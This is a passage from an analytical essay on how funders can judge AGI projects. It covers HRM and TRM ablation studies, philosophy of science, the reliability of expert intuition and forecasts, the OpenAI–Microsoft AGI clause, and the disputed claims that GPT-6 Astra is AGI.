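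Jolicoeur-Martineau published the kind of table that had been missing, showing how design changes affected the new model, TRM. TRM scored 87.4% on hard Sudokus. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered the score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut instead, which adjusts the model using only the last steps of each pass, lowered it to 56.5%. HRM's makers had presented that shortcut as another brain-like feature.

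*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scrutiny to TRM, using a public copy that scores about 40%. The copy gets that score by solving 1,000 altered versions of every puzzle and taking a vote. With a single attempt, it scored 29.25%. It already scored 38.25% after the first of its internal steps, so most of the repeated reasoning added very little during the test. It scored zero when given the wrong identification number for each puzzle, or a blank one.

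TRM's score of zero without an identification number is less conclusive than it sounds, because a model that has always had one will naturally fail when it is removed. A version trained to read the worked examples might not fail, and Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the one copy they tested. Still, TRM's simpler explanation does not make its score evidence of general ability. It does help explain the score, which comes partly from the program being fast enough to run many times and vote on an answer.

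HRM's 32% score was real, but little of it depended on anything that only Sapient had, so these studies give a funder less reason to credit Sapient for it. ARC Prize notes that HRM's outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a much older design that anyone can use.

### Sapient's next model

Three months after the ARC Prize study, Roytburg reported that Sapient's founders were still confident their model would be the first to achieve AGI. In May 2026, the company described itself as an AGI research company and launched a language model with the same two-module design (Sapient Intelligence, 2026).

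The accompanying paper provides the comparison that had been missing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained several designs with about the same amount of computation. These are their scores on DROP, a test of reading and simple arithmetic:

| Design | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1 billion | 82.2% |
| RINS, another looped design | 1 billion | 79.9% |
| Deep transformer | 3 billion | 77.0% |
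| Looped transformer | 1 billion | 76.2% |
| Ordinary transformer | 1 billion | 75.3% |

Here the hierarchy does seem to help, since HRM beat a looped transformer by 6 points with the same amount of computation. The paper also reports that a one-billion-parameter TRM was unstable in training, and that a smaller HRM roughly matched a TRM of the same size using half the computation. This is the best evidence so far for Sapient's design. But Sapient ran the comparison itself, and had changed the model to learn from more of its own steps, which is closer to what Jolicoeur-Martineau had recommended.

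The same paper shows why a single ablation can mislead. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an ordinary transformer scored 40.6%. Two changes to the training method raised its score to 53.2%, and switching to HRM then raised it to 60.7%, a gain of 7.6 points. Without those two changes, switching to HRM gained only 3.1 points. How much a part helps therefore depends on the rest of the system, which is a mild form of the synergy that Goertzel and Wigmore described. So ARC Prize's result is good evidence that hierarchy did little for the 2025 puzzle solver, but weaker evidence about what hierarchy might do elsewhere.

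### Predictions that rivals did not expect

After any of these results, a supporter can adjust the explanation and carry on. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists do this all the time and are often right to. In 1970 he described a research programme as a core of ideas that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by assumptions that they change when results go against them. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for what people already know. One of his favourite examples of a progressive programme was Newton's theory, which Halley used to predict the return of a comet. The comet appeared as predicted, after Halley's death.

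A fair test of a project is whether it predicted results that rival researchers did not expect. A prediction that its next model will score higher does not count, because nearly all of them would expect that too.

HRM's explanation did imply something that rivals would have doubted, namely that removing the hierarchy would badly hurt the score. Imagine that before the ablation, Sapient had given an 80% chance that the transformer would fall at least 15 points behind, and that a sceptic had given this a 10% chance. A gap of 15 points or more would have been 8 times as probable on Sapient's view as on the sceptic's. The gap was in fact about 5 points, to which Sapient would have given 20% and the sceptic 90%. Someone who started with even odds between them should now give Sapient's explanation a probability of:

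20 / (20 + 90) ≈ 18%

The percentages are invented, but teams and their critics could write down real ones before an experiment with almost no effort. The simpler explanation did better because it implied that a plain looped network would match HRM, and TRM beat HRM within two months of the ARC Prize study. HRM-Text may mark a recovery for Sapient, but the evidence would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the comparison after both sides had stated the gap they expected.

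Language model research partly passes this test. Its developers predicted how far the error would fall, though not which abilities would follow, while prominent critics expected the approach to stop improving. OpenCog does worse because its hypothesis of "tricky cognitive synergy", that the parts achieve little until they are combined, explains a lack of results that was already known. OpenCog would do better if its developers forecast which pairs of parts would help each other, and by how much.

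Lakatos's rule has no time limit, and Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody could therefore use it to decide when to stop. This is a serious difficulty, because a strict funder would have ended the neural network research that led to today's models. Most AI researchers had written off neural networks by the 1970s, and they were unfashionable again for years before AlexNet's success in 2012.

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) offers a way around this by separating the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. Scientists accept a theory when it has solved more of the important problems than its rivals, but they can reasonably pursue one that has solved far fewer if it has lately been solving them faster. A funder can likewise support a line of research without believing its founders' claims about AGI. However, a new approach usually looks fast because it solves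 the easy problems first, which is the first-step fallacy again. Laudan's rule works better if critics choose the problems that count.

By that standard, small looped models are worth pursuing. They made progress on puzzles that François Chollet had designed to be hard for deep learning, and Sapient says it trained HRM-Text for about $1,500. At that price, a funder could pay for the next ten experiments, including the ones a sceptic would ask for, while giving very little weight to the claim that Sapient will reach AGI first.

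## How far expert opinion on unfinished research can be trusted

Funders who can't interpret a project's results usually ask an expert in the field. The expert reads the plan, looks at a few results and feels that the project is promising, often without being able to explain fully why. People who judge AGI projects disagree about how far to trust that feeling.

Some skilled people cannot explain their skill. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. It also describes how Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each candidate would do, and still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

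### When intuition is a skill

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein spent his studying experts who judge well. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. Both regard it as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory. It becomes a reliable skill only when the situation contains regular signs of what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

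In a 1992 review of professions, the psychologist James Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants showed real expertise, whereas stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. He added that experts do better when the thing they judge does not keep changing.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A famous founder, a fluent plan and an impressive demonstration can therefore make an expert confident in a project, even if they are weak evidence that it could produce AGI.

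AGI projects do badly on the first condition. Small AI experiments have some regular signs, but without an agreed set of successes, nobody can learn which of them point to AGI. The methods also change every few years, so a sign that was reliable for one generation of systems may be useless for the next.

Experts get less feedback on their judgments of long research projects than on those of short experiments. Someone who judges ten-year projects might see three or four of them finish in a whole career, and people may still argue about why each one failed. Training small models, by comparison, may produce several results in a day.

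The feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth about an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without hand-washing between patients, and so infected them. Experts' opinions of research can also cause the outcomes they predict. If experts dismiss an approach, money and students go elsewhere, and the lack of results then seems to prove them right. This probably happened to neural networks in the 1970s.

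An expert can meet both conditions for one task and neither for another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A researcher may be excellent at choosing the next experiment but have no skill in judging whether the project will produce AGI, and the two judgments would probably feel the same to the researcher.

### What happened to promising ideas

Researchers can test expert opinion on a smaller scale by asking people to rate research ideas, carrying out the ideas, and comparing the ratings with the results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by a 2024 language model. Reviewers had already scored all 43 as written proposals.

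Si and colleagues then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a model.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
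|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The first reviewers overrated the AI ideas. Their average scores for the human ideas held up much better, but their scores for individual human ideas were a poor guide to which would score well afterwards. The correlation between overall scores before and after was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 would be none. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.02. Among the AI ideas, those with the highest excitement scores before tended to get slightly lower ones than the others afterwards.

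These correlations are very uncertain. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different people also did the two sets of reviews, and disagreement between reviewers lowers a correlation even if each has some insight. The study shows that a funder should not expect much from experts' first impressions, but it does not prove that they are worthless.

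The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only a proposal, many assumed the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote that the idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and gains too small to matter. Likewise, an expert who calls an AGI project exciting may mean only that it would be exciting if it worked.

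### Picking the better of two ideas

Asking which of two methods will score higher avoids that ambiguity. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results and asked people and language models to choose the winner. Each pair had been compared on at least three tests, and the winner was the idea that had done better on most of them.

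Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 difficult pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgment. The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, averaged only 60%.

The experts did not agree much either. An individual expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would side with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

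Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right. With so few pairs, each of these percentages could be off by about 14 points. The pairs also came from published papers, which leave out many of the ideas that failed. The model's result is better supported because it also scored 77% on a full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas.

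Before this training, the same model scored about 52% on the full set. So the descriptions of the ideas contained regular signs, which the model learned from thousands of examples with known outcomes. Kahneman and Klein's account would predict this. The human experts probably lacked such feedback, since nobody sees 6,000 research ideas succeed or fail with a clear result each time.

### Newer tests, mostly of models

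Work from 2026 supports this explanation. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past outcomes chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which did not have that training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models records of past experiments made them noticeably better at ranking new ones in the same setting. Records from a different setting also helped, but less.

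Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether models could predict the size of a change's effect as well as its direction. They had models propose changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, ran the changes and compared the results with predictions by five leading models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated large effects, and a judge who did the same would recognise a good idea but underestimate how good it was.

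Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared how well models and people choose a whole series of experiments. The person or model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. They recruited 24 researchers, some recently at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as fast (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured in computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks for their quick feedback, so the result concerns the kind of judgment that experience can improve.

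In other sciences, experts may at least know which outcomes they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) gave specialists descriptions of experiments in the natural sciences and asked them to predict the results. They were right only about 20% of the time, roughly the same as leading models. But they were right on 80% of the questions they had rated most predictable and 5% of those they had rated least predictable. They judged their own limits better than Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence would suggest. A funder could therefore ask experts which parts of a plan they can judge before asking for their opinion of those parts.

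These experiments lasted hours, days or at most a few months, so none of them tested whether anyone can tell which ten-year project will succeed.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

People have collected far more expert opinions about when human-level AI will arrive than about who will build it. The best-known early study is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published in 2012. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'.

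The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person had arrived at their prediction, in which one option was "expert authority", and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people who worked on AGI expected human-level AI considerably sooner than other AI researchers did.

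The clustering of predicted dates 15 to 25 years after each prediction does not depend on that column. It is still a reason for caution, because people who said "about twenty years" in 1970 and people who said it in 2010 cannot all have been right.

Later comparisons scored forecasts against actual outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a large tournament about risks to humanity, in which specialists competed with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. On short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

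Opinions differ on how well AI researchers foresaw the arrival of ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concludes that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey from six years earlier, which asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right". Both could be true, since researchers' forecasts can be right on average even when a particular event surprises most of them.

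### Recent misses in both directions

Most forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect what the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

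| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

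Todd had expected faster progress than most people and still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. One reason for the misses was that Todd did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or the old one would return, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the two.

These misses are less independent than they look. All four questions depend on how quickly the same few models improve, so one wrong assumption about that speed would distort every answer. Progress was also fast in this period, which favors anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. Company leaders may have known more than other people, or they may always predict fast progress and happened to be nearly right during these 18 months. Scores from a period of slow progress would help show which explanation is correct.

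One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent expected a best FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Most of the other median forecasts were also close, though the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

ARC Prize also underestimated AI, on a subject it knew unusually well. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions, it expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and, on average, about half as many. It now thinks its expectation holds for programs that search by brute force, but that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a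 game's rules. ARC Prize still does not regard Astra as AGI, and is considering testing self-improvement and open-ended innovation next.

The designers had watched hundreds of people play the games, but before the release they had seen hardly any games that a leading model could solve, so their experience was mostly with human players.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the opposite mistake. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons for the error. Hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to read. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never spoke to patients.

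Hinton was an expert on image recognition but knew very little about hospitals. He was closer to right about the technology, since by his estimate US regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. His case is a good reason to separate forecasts of what AGI could do in the workplace from forecasts of what employers would do with it, and to ask different people for each.

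### Judges with something to gain

Almost everyone who knows enough to judge an AGI project has some reason to favor one answer. Founders need money and staff, investors want their shares to rise, and rivals want the money to go elsewhere. Critics who have argued for years that an approach will fail would lose some of their reputation if it succeeded.

Selection produces a similar effect even when everyone is honest. People seldom spend ten years on a design they expect to fail, so those who know it best are usually those who already believed in it. A funder who consults only specialists in brain simulation will therefore tend to hear favorable opinions of it. Selection may explain why the AGI researchers in the AI Impacts analysis gave earlier dates than their colleagues.

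A biased opinion can still be useful if one considers how likely the person was to give it anyway. Suppose that 99% of founders with a sound project call it promising, and so do 98% of founders with a hopeless one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the founder's praise is worth almost nothing. Now suppose that a rival would admit to being impressed by 30% of sound projects and only 5% of hopeless ones. The ratio is 6, and a project that started with a 1% chance now has:

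(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7%

The percentages are invented, but they show why an opinion counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a sceptic admits to being surprised. ARC Prize's report on its own mistake is a good example, because ARC Prize had designed its scoring around the gap that Astra closed.

However, people with an interest in the outcome can still be right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the coming advances in mathematics. According to Todd, the critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A funder who had ignored Schmidt for his industry ties and trusted Marcus for having no ties to the leading laboratories would have been misled.

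Language models might eventually judge small experiments less partially than experts do. Bansal and colleagues tested whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, and found no sign of it. They did not test whether a model would be fair to a design meant to replace language models, or to a competitor of the company that built the model.

### What makes an opinion usable

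A funder can learn from an expert's record only if it contains forecasts that could turn out to be false, unlike "This is the most promising approach I have seen in years." Each forecast should have a date, a probability and a result that an outsider can check.

One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Suppose that two experts forecast whether a project will halve its model's error by the end of 2027. One says 90% and the other 60%. Their scores will be:

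| Expert's forecast | If the project succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a confident forecast hurts an expert's score much more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. An expert whose average over many forecasts is no better than 0.25 has added nothing, because anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

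Most people who forecast AI progress would benefit from this discipline. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain it.

A public record is useful even in a simpler form. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the count does not include probabilities, so it is hard to judge how good the record is. Getting 48% right would be excellent if most people had given each prediction a one in five chance, but poor if everyone had expected the predictions to come true.

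AGI itself is too distant for a scored record, so an expert has to break the forecast into parts, some of which will have answers soon. For a laboratory that wants to replace language models with a system that understands the physical world, the parts might be:

- By the end of 2028, its model predicts physical events better than a language model trained at the same cost: 40%.
- If so, it keeps that advantage through two more tenfold increases in computation: 30%.
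- If so, the same design learns language and office work as well as the best models of the time: 20%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 2.4%. An expert who first said 20% now has to explain which probability is too low, or describe how the project could succeed without one of the steps. The second option matters because a long list of required steps can make almost any project look hopeless. The result of the first step will be known within about two years, and that step is close to the kind of experiment that researchers can learn to judge.

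Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem for finding what a team has overlooked. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, then take two minutes to write down why. People find it easier to criticise a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and they don't risk seeming disloyal. A funder could ask outside experts to do the same for a research project, and to put a probability and a date on each reason they give.

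With enough milestone forecasts, a funder can find out which experts predict well and give their opinions more weight. Their track records will not cover the final judgment of whether the finished system is AGI. No expert has had repeated practice at making it, and experts also mean different things by AGI.

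## Whether a claim can be settled when people disagree about what AGI is

If judges define AGI differently, their argument over whether a system qualifies may be only about the word. Two cases help test this worry. For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed, so both companies had strong reasons to find a workable test. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and NVIDIA's chief executive said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, or was arriving about then, and outsiders had an actual system to examine.

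### The contract that depended on AGI

Willison recounts that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would decide when a system met that definition. Outsiders therefore had no way to tell how anyone would know when OpenAI had reached the licence's limit.

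By 2023 OpenAI had left the decision to its nonprofit board. VentureBeat reported that the board's six members would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover that system. Anyone could check whether the board had made a decision, but not whether it was a good one. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual to give a board such a specific question but saw no legal obstacle. The answer also depended on who was on the board. Three of the six members were OpenAI executives, including its president, Greg Brockman. By the end of November 2023, after the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive, only one of the six was still on the board.

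The two companies also had a private test for AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this figure as an addition to the charter's definition and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

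Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, so the companies could still have argued about forecasts. Profit is also a poor sign of generality. A narrow program that sold extremely well could earn $100 billion, and a general one might never earn that much if rivals forced its price down. Outsiders could not check the wording because the companies had not published the agreement.

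According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel agreed, revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire by 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI.

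The expert panel was an improvement because the company making the claim would no longer be its only judge. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies published no criteria for the panel and did not say who would be on it. The panel's vote would have settled the question under the contract, but different experts might have voted the other way. OpenAI made no declaration while these terms applied, so the process was never tested.

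OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. These dates are easy to check, and the companies no longer needed to decide what counted as AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft never agreed on a test for AGI that outsiders could apply. They reduced how much depended on whether a model was AGI, until nothing did. This was sensible for two businesses that wanted to plan ahead, but it gave up the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of OpenAI's commercial deals. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models whether or not they are AGI.

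### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When a journalist asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, as Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports.

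Brockman was just as loose in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all."

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" without defining it. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site's home town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips that trained Astra. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,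 published an essay urging extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though Information Age also quotes him as saying it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

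A year earlier, OpenAI could have gained money and freedom by declaring AGI, which would have been a reason to distrust it if it had. By September 2026 it no longer had that motive, but the panel was also gone, so Brockman could offer an opinion that nobody had to verify while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Neither he nor Huang named a result that would prove him wrong, so their statements add almost nothing to the evidence from Astra's tests.

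### Two scores on the same games

Those who thought AGI had arrived could point to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard harness, where Astra kept only the notes it wrote. It measured 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which also let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so it could continue using them.

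| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what it could remember. Astra did almost as well at low effort as at high when it kept its reasoning, but its score depended heavily on effort when it didn't. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games but often failed to write down what it would need later.

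The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since human players remember what they just tried without taking notes. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the other shows what a model can do with tools its maker designed. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

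ARC Prize would not have called Astra AGI even if it had scored perfectly with both harnesses. When ARC Prize released the test, it warned that solving the games would not be proof of AGI, because they have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. The games also cover only a small part of the skills that ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires, though Astra's result is very good evidence for that part. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

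### Mixed results and changing figures

Astra did less well on other tests. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than the best models from Anthropic and Meta. Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On software engineering tasks, it used about 70% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that models process. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, and the average task on the general index cost about 75% more.

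Astra also fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations. This test is the closest of these to the charter's definition of AGI, so the drop counts against the claim that Astra meets that definition. It does not settle the question, because rankings compare models with each other and do not show whether they outperform people.

OpenAI's figures changed during the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The mathematics score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Two Stanford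 researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

Some of the changes look harmless. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize measured the same two scores at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may have replaced one setting's result with the other's. It disclosed that it reports the best score at any effort. The changes in the reported hallucination rate are more troubling. If people had agreed beforehand that an AGI must have a rate below 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again in about a day, even though the model had not changed.

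The AGI Society, whose members study general intelligence, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for some of the oldest tests, including the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on a test of expert mathematics but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step business tasks.

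The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The warning is right when the claim is that Astra is AGI, but the proof does count towards a claim that OpenAI's project could produce AGI, because the same project built both systems.

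### The case that AGI is already here

Some people reached Huang's conclusion months before Astra. The critical essay *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* describes two such claims from early 2026, one by an investment firm and one by a group of academics, who cited a "cascade of evidence" from what language models could do.

The best version of their case begins with how we judge people. We consider a stranger generally intelligent after talking to them and watching them deal with a few different problems, without examining their brain or requiring them to be good at everything. No one person can solve open problems in mathematics, draft contracts in several languages, write large programs and also learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most players. If someone could do even half of this, nobody would question their general intelligence.

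People also have surprising weaknesses. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and a person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories yet still reason and converse well. If we call that person intelligent, a model's poor memory cannot by itself prove that it lacks general intelligence. Walsh was sure that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a clever tester could also find trivial things that an adult can't do.

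History also supports this side, since later models got past several obstacles that critics had expected to stop them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that AGI is already here but not yet very good, and that independent critics keep moving the standard for it further away. This position is coherent. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, one of the frameworks on the AGI Society's list, separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs, so a system could be fully general and still mediocre.

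### The case that it is not

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the academics never properly defined intelligence. He thinks their evidence amounts to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. This may be a good point about minds, but it would apply equally to a machine that did every job perfectly. It therefore does little to settle whether a system meets most laboratories' definitions, which concern what a system can do.

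A better objection is that present systems are unreliable when they work alone. Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra could complete fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so earlier models must have made most of those mistakes. Still, a system that outperforms people at most valuable work should be able to keep a shop open, and Astra's score of 41.4% on business tasks gives little reason to think it could.

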